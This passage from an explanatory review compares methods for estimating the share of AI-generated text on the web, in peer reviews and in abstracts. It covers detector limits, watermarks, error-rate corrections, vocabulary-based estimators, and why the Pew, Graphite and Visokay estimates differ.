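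"Texts this detector flags" is one such category. Sensitivity can therefore exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV, however clever the detector. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, and the area under the best curve this rule allows gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that flags 1% of human texts could then catch at most 21% of machine texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that as models get better at imitating people, TV shrinks and detection approaches random guessing.

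Researchers accept the mathematics but disagree about how large TV is and whether it will keep shrinking. Mitchell and colleagues point out that DetectGPT still worked well on the largest models they could test, so TV may not shrink steadily as models grow. They add that companies now train chatbots on human feedback as well as to imitate human text, which may keep the chatbots' writing distinctive. The tests above support them so far, because a detector can catch 98.3% of AI reviews and flag almost no human ones only if TV is close to 1 for that kind of text.

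Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the limit applies to a single sample. Even when one text gives little evidence of its source, several from the same source give more, and the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine collections rises towards 1 as the collections grow. A longer text helps in the same way.

Suppose the detector above, with 1% false positives and 21% sensitivity, checks 15 texts by one author, and the author is classified as a machine if it flags at least two. If its errors are independent, this rule wrongly accuses a human author about 1% of the time and catches a machine about 85% of the time. Halving the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text roughly quadruples the number of texts required.

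Detectors can make fewer errors when they judge several texts from the same source together. In a study of websites by He and Govindan, judging each site by one page missed 15.2% of the machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.70% of the others. With 15 pages per site, those rates fell to 1.5% and 0.12%. The gain depends on the errors being at least partly independent. If a human author's style resembles a model's, the detector will make the same mistake on every text, and more samples from that author will only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

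### Marking text at the source

A model's maker can avoid the guesswork by building a signal into the output. Emi and Spero describe a watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) that designates some tokens as "green" and makes the model use them more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows which tokens are green can count them. If half of all tokens are green, a 200-token human text should contain about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts.

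Google watermarks Gemini's text with SynthID, which also biases word choice in a way that only a matching detector can recognise. In 2024 the company reported a trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

Provenance metadata records which tools made or edited a file. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, a program attaches this metadata to the file as a signed record. This suits photographs and video better than prose, since copying a paragraph from a chatbot into a web page does not copy the record.

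Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, where technically feasible. The act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment that year gave providers of systems already on the market more time. The requirement does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the user's text substantially unchanged. A separate rule requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

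These marks cannot yet be used to count AI text. Many open models carry no watermark, and anyone can run them without their maker's cooperation. Each company's watermark needs its own detector, so a researcher would need access to all of them to check a single page. Paraphrasing or translating a text weakens or removes the signal, and a short answer may contain too few free choices of wording to carry one. The exemptions in Article 50 also leave out much of the AI-edited prose that makes up a large part of some published estimates. The machine-learning conference ICML was able to watermark AI-written peer reviews in 2026 only because it controlled the manuscripts that reviewers would upload.

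A watermark is strong evidence of AI involvement, but the lack of one is hardly any evidence that a human wrote the text. If half of the AI text on the web came from models that add watermarks, and a third of those watermarks survived editing and copying, a perfect count of watermarks would find one-sixth of the AI text. Nobody knows either fraction for the real web, so researchers could report such a count only as a minimum.

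## Turning detector flags and word counts into a share

Anyone who knows how often a detector makes each kind of mistake can correct its count of flagged documents. Epidemiologists use the same method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Some researchers estimate the AI-generated share from changes in vocabulary instead of flags, but their methods use almost the same equation.

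### The correction formula

Let θ be the prevalence, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. Flags come from two sources. AI-involved documents make up a fraction θ of the total, and the detector flags a fraction *s* of them. Human documents make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the detector flags a fraction *f* of those. The flagged share *q* is therefore

*q* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)*f*

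Solving for θ gives

θ = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if every document were human. Dividing by *s* − *f* corrects for the AI documents that the detector missed.

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 documents, so that *q* is 0.10. The estimated prevalence depends heavily on the error rates.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Calculation | Estimated prevalence |
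|---|---|---|---|
| 0.725 | 0.01 | 0.090 / 0.715 | 13% |
| 0.363 | 0.01 | 0.090 / 0.353 | 25% |
| 0.725 | 0.045 | 0.055 / 0.680 | 8% |

These are realistic error rates for a single detector, Open Pangram. The higher sensitivity is for AI-generated text in English, and the lower is for other languages. Visokay and colleagues set the detector's cut-off to give a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark texts, but it wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English-language web pages.

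A larger sample would not reduce the uncertainty much. In a random sample of 10,000, chance variation moves the flagged share by only about 0.6 points either way, while the estimate ranges from 8% to 25% depending on the error rates chosen.

When AI text is rare, the false-positive rate matters more than sensitivity, because most documents are human-written and even a small error rate on them produces many false flags. In the first row of the table, raising *f* by one point lowers the estimate by about 1.2 points, while raising *s* by one point lowers it by only 0.2. Sensitivity matters more once prevalence passes 50%.

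Some researchers subtract *f* from *q* but don't divide by *s* − *f*. Because *s* − *f* is at most 1, *q* − *f* is a lower bound on θ. Visokay and colleagues report that Russo and colleagues did this for peer reviews, and that Elazar and Antoniak applied the full correction to Pangram's labels on recent research preprints.

### False positives on real web pages

Visokay and colleagues measured *f* by running their detectors on 30 Common Crawl snapshots from a control period, January 2019 to December 2021. This improves on a benchmark because the control pages come from the same archive as the pages the researchers want to measure.

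The 4.5% rate is for English-only pages. On pages that contain English and at least one other language, Open Pangram's rate was 28.5%. About a quarter of the pages in the study are bilingual in this way, so mistakes on those pages alone would add about seven percentage points to an uncorrected share. Binoculars-Falcon flagged only 2.8% of the bilingual pages.

The two detectors also make different mistakes on English pages. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% of pages on .com sites and 2.2% on .edu sites, while Binoculars-Falcon wrongly flagged 3.0% and 4.9%. Binoculars-Falcon did worst on short pages, and Open Pangram did worst on long ones. Applying a single false-positive rate would overcorrect for some pages and undercorrect for others, so Visokay and colleagues estimate separate rates by language, length, type of site and how well connected the site is.

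Pew Research Center found that the same Open Pangram model flagged only about 1% of early English pages. One reason for the difference is probably the cut-off, which Pew chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial model. Another is that Visokay and colleagues deliberately sampled many pages from the web's best-connected sites, where Open Pangram makes the most mistakes (7.9%, compared with 2.7% on the least connected sites). If English pages are spread across sites like other pages, weighting each group by its share of the web would reduce the 4.5% to about 3% and raise the estimate in the table's last row from 8% to 10%.

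Some of the early flags might have been correct, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced some web text before 2022. Counting such text as human makes *f* too high and the estimated share too low. To check this, Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from the control period, and it flagged two. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, but Pangram 4 found no AI writing on any of those. Nearly all of the early flags therefore look like mistakes, though the check works only if Pangram 4 can recognise text from older models.

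### Sensitivity from labelled texts

Visokay and colleagues measured sensitivity on collections of labelled texts, leaving out any that a detector's developer had used to train it. Including the EditLens texts would have raised Open Pangram's sensitivity on AI-generated English from 0.725 to 0.899. Because sensitivity is in the denominator of the correction, the higher value would have made the estimated prevalence about a fifth too low.

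Across the remaining collections, Open Pangram's sensitivity to English text with any AI involvement ranges from 0.66 to 1.00, and that of Binoculars-Falcon ranges from 0.36 to 0.73. Visokay and colleagues treat each collection as one example from a range of possible sensitivities instead of averaging the results into one number. The width of that range carries through to their final estimate.

They had only one labelled collection for languages other than English, and its AI text came from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages in their sample are in languages that no labelled collection covers. The figure of 0.363 is therefore a rough average and may not describe Open Pangram's performance in any particular language.

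### Combining two detectors

A second detector helps separate likely AI text from likely mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text, and Open Pangram and Binoculars-Falcon make mistakes independently. Open Pangram has a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, while Binoculars-Falcon's are 72.7% and 3%.

| Verdict | AI pages | Human pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
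| Both flag the page | 105 | 1 | 106 |
| Only Open Pangram flags it | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Only Binoculars-Falcon flags it | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Neither flags it | 15 | 741 | 756 |

A page that both detectors flag is almost certainly AI, while a page that only Open Pangram flags is nearly as likely to be human as AI. Researchers can see only the last column, so they look for the prevalence and error rates that best reproduce it. Visokay and colleagues do this with a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it.

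The assumption that the two detectors make mistakes independently holds for human text. Of 1.77 million early English pages, 5,278 were flagged by both detectors, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. The assumption fails for AI text, because the detectors tend to miss the same documents. The model treats a page that both miss as strong evidence of human authorship, so it underestimates the AI share. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of the model because its mistakes overlap even more with Open Pangram's.

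A high agreement rate between two detectors can be misleading, because detectors that rarely flag anything agree most of the time by chance. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with the same company's commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and they agreed on 96%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. That implies they would have agreed on about 90% of pages by chance.

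The second detector, Binoculars-Falcon, contributed less to the web estimate than the table suggests. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, far fewer than its results on labelled texts predict. Visokay and colleagues' model puts its sensitivity at 4.6% for the control period, close to its false-positive rate, so its flags in that period carry almost no information. The model allows a higher sensitivity after 2021, but only about 18%. The web estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

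### Error rates after 2021

The control period can't show how often detectors wrongly flag human pages from 2026. A rise in flags after 2021 could mean more AI text or more detector mistakes. Visokay and colleagues allow each error rate to change once, at the end of the control period, and then hold it constant.

Their published estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. They tried 14 other versions of the model that also allowed a single shift in the false-positive rate and let prevalence change over time, which gave estimates from 22.3% to 24.2%. With no shift, the estimate rose to 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they instead let the false-positive rate change gradually, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. They could not tell from the data whether the rate had changed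 gradually or in a single shift. The published interval assumes a single shift, so it understates the real uncertainty.

The fitted shifts in sensitivity are also well outside the range that Visokay and colleagues had considered likely. The model cut Open Pangram's estimated odds of catching an AI page in English by more than half, and doubled them for other languages. These shifts suggest that labelled collections are a poor guide to how detectors perform on web pages.

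### Reweighting to the whole crawl

The last step corrects for differences between the sample and the whole crawl. Visokay and colleagues sorted pages into groups by language, length, type of site and connectedness. They estimated the prevalence in each group, then weighted each estimate by the number of pages in that group across the whole crawl.

Suppose half of a sample comes from well-connected sites, where 12% of pages contain AI text, and half comes from obscure sites, where 27% do. The sample average is 19.5%. If obscure sites hold 90% of all pages, weighting the sample to match gives a share of 25.5%.

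The table shows how each assumption behind their estimate could be wrong, and which way the error would push the result.

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from before 2022 are human | GPT-2 or GPT-3 wrote some of them | Too low |
| Sensitivity on English pages is close to its benchmark value | Detectors catch less AI text on real pages | Too low |
| Open Pangram catches about a third of AI text in other languages | It catches more of what newer models write | Too high |
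| Detectors miss AI pages independently | They miss the same pages | Too low |
| The false-positive rate changed only once | It has kept rising | Too high |
| Sampled pages represent the rest of their group | They differ from the others | Could be either |

### The mixture model

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treat a collection of sentences from peer reviews as a mixture of human and AI writing:

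(1 − α)P_human + αP_AI

P_human is the probability that a human reviewer would write a given sentence, P_AI is the probability that a model would, and α is the AI share. The method has four steps:

1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, and have a model write reviews of papers from the same conference using the instructions given to human reviewers.
2. For each adjective, count what fraction of the human sentences contain it and what fraction of the AI sentences do.
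3. Calculate P_human and P_AI for each new sentence by multiplying the probabilities that each adjective is present or absent.
4. Find the α that makes the whole collection most probable. This is the value that maximises the sum, over all sentences, of log((1 − α)P_human + αP_AI).

To illustrate step 4, suppose the adjective "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. In a new collection of 10,000 sentences, it appears in 200. The table gives the log-likelihood for three values of α, and the α whose log-likelihood is closest to zero fits best.

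| α | Expected sentences with "commendable" | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | −1,019.5 |
| 10% | 200 | −980.4 |
| 20% | 300 | −999.8 |

The best estimate of the share is 10%. The correction formula gives the same answer, (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.11 − 0.01) = 0.10, because a single word works like a weak detector with a sensitivity of 11% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Liang and colleagues combine all non-technical adjectives, which provides far more evidence than one word does. In reviews for the 2024 ICLR conference, "commendable" was 9.8 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, and "meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely.

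Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known AI shares between 0% and 25%. Its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share, while the best detector they compared it with was off by as much as 11.2 points on reviews from other conferences. However, the method estimated AI shares of 1.6% to 2.4% even for human reviews written before ChatGPT, so an estimate of 2% is not evidence of AI use.

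α mostly reflects heavy rewriting. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate barely rose. When they had a model expand a reviewer's outline into a full review, the method counted the result as AI text. A share from this method is therefore not directly comparable with one from Open Pangram, which is also meant to detect lighter editing. α is also a share of sentences, so an α of 10% could mean that a tenth of reviewers generated their whole review or that every reviewer generated a tenth of it.

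The method depends on the AI reviews collected in step 1, so researchers have to guess which model people used and how they prompted it. Liang and colleagues got consistent results whether they used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to produce the reviews. They still advise choosing the model closest to what people were using when the texts were written.

Later researchers have used the model to judge individual texts, which it was not designed for. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) uses it to identify AI-assisted reviews, after excluding any text that contains no words from a fixed list. A single review gives much less evidence than thousands do, and the filter excludes AI text from any language model that avoids the listed words.

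### Excess vocabulary

*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) uses no AI texts, so its method doesn't require guessing which model people used. It adapts a method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. The paper makes the same comparison for word use in 14.4 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

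For each word, they calculated the fraction of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the trend to 2024:

expected 2024 frequency = 2022 frequency + 2 × (2022 frequency − 2021 frequency)

A word's excess is its observed 2024 frequency minus its expected frequency. If the word was becoming less common, the expected frequency is its 2022 frequency, which makes the estimate more cautious. The calculation leaves out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected that year's frequencies.

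Suppose a word appears in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.3% in 2022. At that rate, its expected frequency in 2024 is 4.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 4.9%. If 7.9% of 2024 abstracts contain it, the excess is 3 percentage points. Assuming that language models caused the excess, at least 3% of abstracts were written or edited with one.

This is a lower bound because a model doesn't put the word in every abstract it edits, and some of those abstracts would have contained it anyway. In the correction formula, the excess is *q* − *f*. Dividing it by *s* − *f*, where *s* is the fraction of AI-edited abstracts that contain the word, would give the full share. Kobak and colleagues do not know *s*, so they report only the excess. If *s* were 40% in the example, the share would be 0.03 / (0.40 − 0.049), or about 8.5%.

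The study's largest excess for a single word was 4.5 percentage points, for "potential". Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a group raises the lower bound. A group of 222 rare words gave 11.1%, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial", "notably" and "across", gave 11.0%. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), used more data from 2024 and raised the bound to 13.5%.

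New research topics also change vocabulary, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years. Between 2013 and 2019 no word had an excess of more than one point. During the Covid pandemic some reached 3.7 points, but nearly all of them were subject words, such as "respiratory". Kobak and colleagues sorted words into subject and style without seeing which year each came from, and 319 of the 382 excess words in early 2024 were style words like "intricate". This is good evidence that new research topics did not cause the change in 2024.

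Kobak and colleagues chose the ten common words to produce the largest possible excess, then measured the excess on the same abstracts. This can inflate the result, because the choice favours words that happened to be unusually common in that sample. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) avoids this by choosing its marker words from half of the journals and measuring them in the other half.

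The Korean study also shows that the bound can be far below the true share. When the researchers had a GPT model write abstracts, the most common marker word, meaning "in particular", appeared in 47% of them. Even if that model wrote every abstract in Korea, counting the word would give a bound of no more than 47%. Counting a group of words narrows the gap but still misses AI abstracts that contain none of them.

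The bound also depends on how people edit. Kobak and colleagues found little excess vocabulary in the United Kingdom and Australia and much more in China and South Korea. They point out that native speakers may use models just as often but remove more of the unnatural words. A difference in excess vocabulary between two groups is therefore weak evidence of a difference in AI use.

### Errors in the expected frequency

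If the expected frequency is too low, the excess could be larger than the share of abstracts that went through a model and would no longer be a lower bound. Scientific writing was already changing before ChatGPT. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on how people use computers, found that most measures of style were already drifting slowly. The passive voice, for example, became almost half as common over that period. Kobak and colleagues' formula allows for a steady trend, but it estimates the trend from only two years.

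Longer texts can also look like AI use, because they are more likely to contain any given word. If people use a word once in every 1,000 words on average, about 18% of 200-word abstracts would contain it, compared with about 22% of 250-word abstracts. Growth from 200 to 250 words would therefore produce an excess of four percentage points without any change in style. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) describes a related mistake in earlier work on question-and-answer sites, where posts seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT because answers had become longer.

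Liu also objects that these studies follow one large collection over time without a comparison group. Comparing places that differed in access to models, or in whether they banned AI text, would show more clearly whether models caused the change.

The error also grows with each year after 2022. Researchers estimating AI use in 2026 have to extend the trend for four years, because AI use already affects the data from 2023 onward. If the yearly trend is wrong by half a point, the expected frequency is wrong by one point in 2024 and by two points in 2026.

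### When the marker words change

The best-known marker words have already become less reliable. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in preprint abstracts after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Other words that models overuse, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept rising. Writers probably learned to delete the words known as signs of ChatGPT and left the less conspicuous ones, but model makers may also have changed how their models write.

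Both vocabulary methods underestimate AI use when models start using a marker word less often. In the one-word example above, models used "commendable" in 11% of their sentences. If a new model uses it in only 6%, and models still write a tenth of all sentences, the word will appear in 1.5% of sentences. A mixture model with the old reference texts would estimate an AI share of 5% instead of 10%.

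The excess-vocabulary method handles new models better because it searches the whole vocabulary for words that have become more frequent, so it finds new markers without new AI texts. In the Korean study, the list of marker words grew from 6 in 2024 to 47 in 2026. The mixture model needs new AI texts whenever the models people use change noticeably.

The opposite error occurs if people pick up vocabulary from reading AI text. Suppose none of the sampled text is AI-generated, but human writers start using "commendable" in 1.5% of sentences instead of 1%. The mixture model would again estimate an AI share of 5%, when the true share is zero. Kobak and colleagues' method would also find an excess of half a percentage point for the word. Their comparison with earlier years does not rule out imitation, since people could only have started imitating ChatGPT after its release. Imitation would also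 raise detectors' false-positive rates.

Words that appear together help somewhat to tell the two explanations apart. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that papers with one word associated with language models have become much more likely to contain others. We would expect this if a model rewrote whole passages, whereas a person who has picked up one fashionable word may not have picked up the rest. But people who read a lot of AI prose could absorb several of these words at once, and according to the study, its results show changing language and do not directly prove how people use models.

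Researchers can also have a model rewrite old human texts to see whether the rewrites show the change they observed. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrasting phrases in research on language technology, describes such a test by Mak and Walasek. They found that the style of 4,820 student reports changed after ChatGPT's release, and that GPT rewrites of older reports showed several of the same changes. This links the changes to language models, although students who had learned to write like ChatGPT would produce them too.

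All of these methods need a collection of text known to be human-written, and for most kinds of writing the reliable supply ends in 2022. Researchers could ask people to write new texts under observation, but that is expensive. The AITDNA collection has 95 human texts gathered this way, which is too few to measure a low false-positive rate.

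## The AI-generated share of web pages

Pew Research Center, Graphite and Visokay and colleagues all drew their pages from Common Crawl. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) instead used pages from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages. They found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform and weirdly cheerful*, their sample covers English-language sites from August 2022 to May 2025.

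| Study | Sample | What counts | Detector | Correction for errors | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 490,000 English pages from 49 snapshots, January 2021 to July 2026 | Score of 0.2 or more out of 1 | Open Pangram | None | 10% of all pages, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, one page from each | AI-generated or AI-assisted text | Pangram v3 | None | 35% of new sites |
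| Graphite | 55,400 dated English articles, January 2020 to March 2026 | Mostly AI text | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | Error rates measured, share not adjusted | 50% of new articles |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, January 2019 to August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars-Falcon on English text | Both kinds of error | 24% of all pages |

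### New pages

Pew Research Center describes its 35% as broadly in line with Dolezal and colleagues' 35%, but the match is partly coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, whereas Pew sampled pages, so a site with 10,000 pages was 10,000 times as likely to appear in Pew's sample as a site with one. If 99 people each wrote a ten-page site by hand and one company generated a site of 1,000 pages, AI would account for 1% of the sites and about half of the pages. The figures also cover different periods. Dolezal and colleagues' figure describes sites that were new in mid-2025, while Pew's covers pages dated between November 2022 and July 2026.

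Pew's 35% and Graphite's 50% are easier to reconcile, because both describe dated English pages in Common Crawl. Graphite's 50% covers only the latest quarter, and its share was 36% at the end of ChatGPT's first year and 48% at the end of its second. If publishers put out the same number of articles every month and the share rose steadily within each year, the average over the whole period to March 2026 would be about 38%, close to Pew's figure. Unlike Graphite, Pew also counts AI-edited pages, which raises its figure, and includes pages that are not articles, which lowers it.

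Detector error barely affects Graphite's estimate, at least on Graphite's own tests. The three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT. To measure how often the detectors miss AI text, Graphite had GPT-5 summarise old articles in 100 words, and three recent models each wrote 2,000 new articles from the summaries. The detectors missed about 1% on average, and at worst, Copyleaks missed 4.9% of the articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Applying the correction formula with the average error rates lowers the estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%. But these test articles came straight from the models, and the detectors probably miss more than 1% if many website owners rework their drafts before publishing.

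Graphite's choice of pages matters more. It kept only pages whose code labels them as articles for search engines. Sites that add this label are probably run by people who care about search traffic, and those people have the most reason to produce articles cheaply. The 50% figure may therefore overstate the AI-generated share of all new articles, and it is weak evidence about other kinds of new pages.

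### Where the AI text is

Visokay and colleagues sampled 20,000 domains (website names such as example.org) from each snapshot, then randomly selected about 72,000 pages per snapshot from those domains. They sorted the domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high when many well-linked domains link to a site. They included all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. A simple random sample would contain very few of these. The two lowest tiers hold 99% of domains, including those of a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

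In August 2026 the AI share was 11.6% in the top tier and rose steadily down the tiers to 27.5% in the lowest. Top-tier sites differ from the rest in language, page length and type of domain, but giving every tier the same mix of these only changes the two shares to 11.1% and 26.7%. The AI share therefore seems to depend on a site's position in the link network, or on something related to that position that the study did not record, such as whether the site employs an editor.

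According to the paper's summary, about four-fifths of the growth in AI text came from the two lowest tiers, but those tiers also hold 70.5% of the pages. With the mix of tiers held fixed, the AI share grew by 24 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026 in the two lowest tiers, which contain the more obscure sites, and by 16 points in the other four, which contain the better-known ones.

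Domain endings show a wider spread, and here Pew Research Center published figures of its own.

| Domain ending | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, samples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Both studies found the highest AI share on commercial sites and the lowest on university and government sites. Their estimates differ by a factor of a little over three for .com and .org, about the same as for English pages overall, and by a factor of six or seven for .edu and .gov. Pew's 2026 figures for .edu and .gov are barely above the 0.2% to 0.6% that its detector flagged in 2021, when nearly every flag was a mistake, so Pew's data contain little sign of AI text on government pages. The samples are small (0.8% of 669 .gov pages is five pages), but chance would not explain the difference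 between 5.8% and 0.8%.

The estimates by language are less certain than those by domain. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for pages that mix English with another language, and 17.0% for pages with no English. When they varied their model's assumptions, the English-only figure stayed between 32.2% and 33.6%, as long as they let detector performance change after 2021 and AI use change over time. The figure for pages without English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%. English pages have the higher share in all of these versions, so the ranking looks solid, but the size of the gap is less certain.

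The AI-generated share is higher for long pages than short ones, at 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% for those under 150 words. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because detectors miss more AI text in short passages but Visokay and colleagues assumed the same sensitivity for every length.

### 10% or 33% of English pages

Pew's estimate of 10% and Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8% are the hardest pair to reconcile because both teams ran Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl.

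Suppose the two teams sampled the same kind of page and Pew simply missed a lot of AI text. Pew flagged 10% of pages and has a false-positive rate of about 1%. For the true share to be 32.8%, the correction formula requires a sensitivity of

0.01 + (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.328 = 0.28

Pew's detector would have to catch only 28% of the pages with AI text. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the AI texts among labelled English texts at Visokay and colleagues' cut-off.

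The correction that Visokay and colleagues applied does not explain the gap either, although it is the most visible difference between the studies. They report that, before 2022, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate ranges from 0.58 to 0.97 across their groups of English pages, so the fitted sensitivity for those years must be at least 97%. The shift that the model adds for later years lowers it to about 93%, which is still high enough that the correction changes little. Open Pangram must therefore have flagged about a third of their English-only pages before the correction, against a tenth of Pew's. The gap has to come from the pages the teams chose, the text they gave the detector, or the cut-off.

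Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. Across all years and languages, 58% of Common Crawl's pages meet that minimum. The rest include login screens, navigation pages and near-empty listings. Pew Research Center's methodology mentions no minimum length. If the short pages contain no detectable AI text, an AI share of 32.8% among the longer English pages becomes 19% among all English pages, and this difference is the largest single part of the gap.

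Studies differ in which text from a page they give the detector. Visokay and colleagues used a program that extracts the main text and drops menus, footers and other repeated material. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text version of the page body. A shop page might have 90 words of AI-written description among 300 words of menus and delivery terms, so a detector run on the whole page would be reading mostly human or template text. He, Govindan and colleagues built a classifier of whole websites that missed 13.7% of the machine-written sites when it used every English page. It missed 6.0% after they dropped pages of fewer than 200 tokens, and 1.5% after they also removed lists, fragments and repeated text.

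The teams also set different cut-offs. On early web pages, Pew's procedure flagged about 1%, while Visokay and colleagues' flagged about 3% after weighting by site. Short pages in Pew's sample explain part of the difference, but adjusting for them still gives 1.7% (58% of 3%), which is above Pew's 1%. Pew's procedure is evidently stricter, because of either the cut-off or the extra text.

The remaining differences are small. Visokay and colleagues weight their groups by page counts, so they estimate the same thing as Pew's simple random sample. The studies are a month apart, which accounts for less than one percentage point at the rate they found. Pew may have included some pages that mix English with another language, and including such pages would lower Visokay and colleagues' comparable figure from 32.8% to 27.6%. But Pew is unlikely to have included many, because it flagged only 1% of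 pages in 2021 and 2022, while Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of early mixed-language pages in Visokay and colleagues' tests.

Pew's figure can be adjusted step by step towards the other one, using Open Pangram's 72.5% sensitivity on AI-generated English text.

| Step | AI share |
|---|---|
| Pages that Pew flagged | 10% |
| Corrected for both kinds of error: 0.09 / 0.715 | 12.6% |
| As a share of pages with enough text: 0.126 / 0.58 | 21.7% |
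| Visokay and colleagues' estimate | 32.8% |

These steps reduce the gap from more than three to one to about one and a half to one. Visokay and colleagues made a rough version of the same adjustment in the opposite direction. They say that with no text extraction, and with every English page in the denominator, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of pages. They describe this range as one that "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it.

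The remaining difference could be Pew's error or theirs. Pew's procedure would explain all of it only if its sensitivity were 48%. Menus and a stricter cut-off might lower it that far. But Pew's check with the commercial detector Pangram 3.3 gave a similar overall share, so that detector would also have to miss about half of the AI pages. Its successor, Pangram 4, misses about 13% of AI texts on benchmarks.

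Alternatively, Open Pangram may now make more mistakes on human pages than it did before 2022, and Visokay and colleagues' model may count some of those mistakes as AI text. They used Pangram 4, a better detector, to check pages from the control period but not pages from 2025 or 2026, where the flags matter most. Running a commercial detector on a few thousand recent English pages, such as Pew's, once with the menus and once without, would probably settle the question.

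He, Govindan and colleagues provide a partial check that does not depend on Pangram. They classified 117,000 sites, each with at least 15 English pages of continuous prose, by pooling Binoculars scores over 15 pages per site. They found that machine-written text dominated 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, compared with 2.0% in late 2022. They call their figure a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. The figure is a share of sites, so it does not directly estimate the share of pages, but a lower bound of about a fifth fits the range from 22% to 33% much better than it fits 10%.

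The AI-generated share of English pages with at least a paragraph of text seems likely to be between a fifth and a third. Pew's 10% is a reasonable estimate of a different figure, the share of all English addresses in the archive that lead to a page with obvious AI text.

### Whether growth has levelled off

Graphite found that mostly-AI articles made up 49.6% of new articles in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last quarter of that year and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. These differences could be due to chance, because Graphite has roughly 3,000 articles for each quarter since ChatGPT's release, which gives a margin of error of almost two percentage points either way. Graphite's earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), relied on one detector and gave shares 3.3 points higher on average. It found that the AI share levelled off from May 2024, while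 the new study dates the plateau from early 2025. Graphite suspects that the share stopped rising because publishers lost interest when AI articles did badly in search results.

Visokay and colleagues found the opposite trend. They estimated that the AI share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

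A share of existing pages can keep rising after the share of new pages has stopped. Let *S* be the AI share of existing pages, *F* the AI share of new pages, and *r* the fraction of the archive that new pages replace each year. Then

yearly change in *S* = *r*(*F* − *S*)

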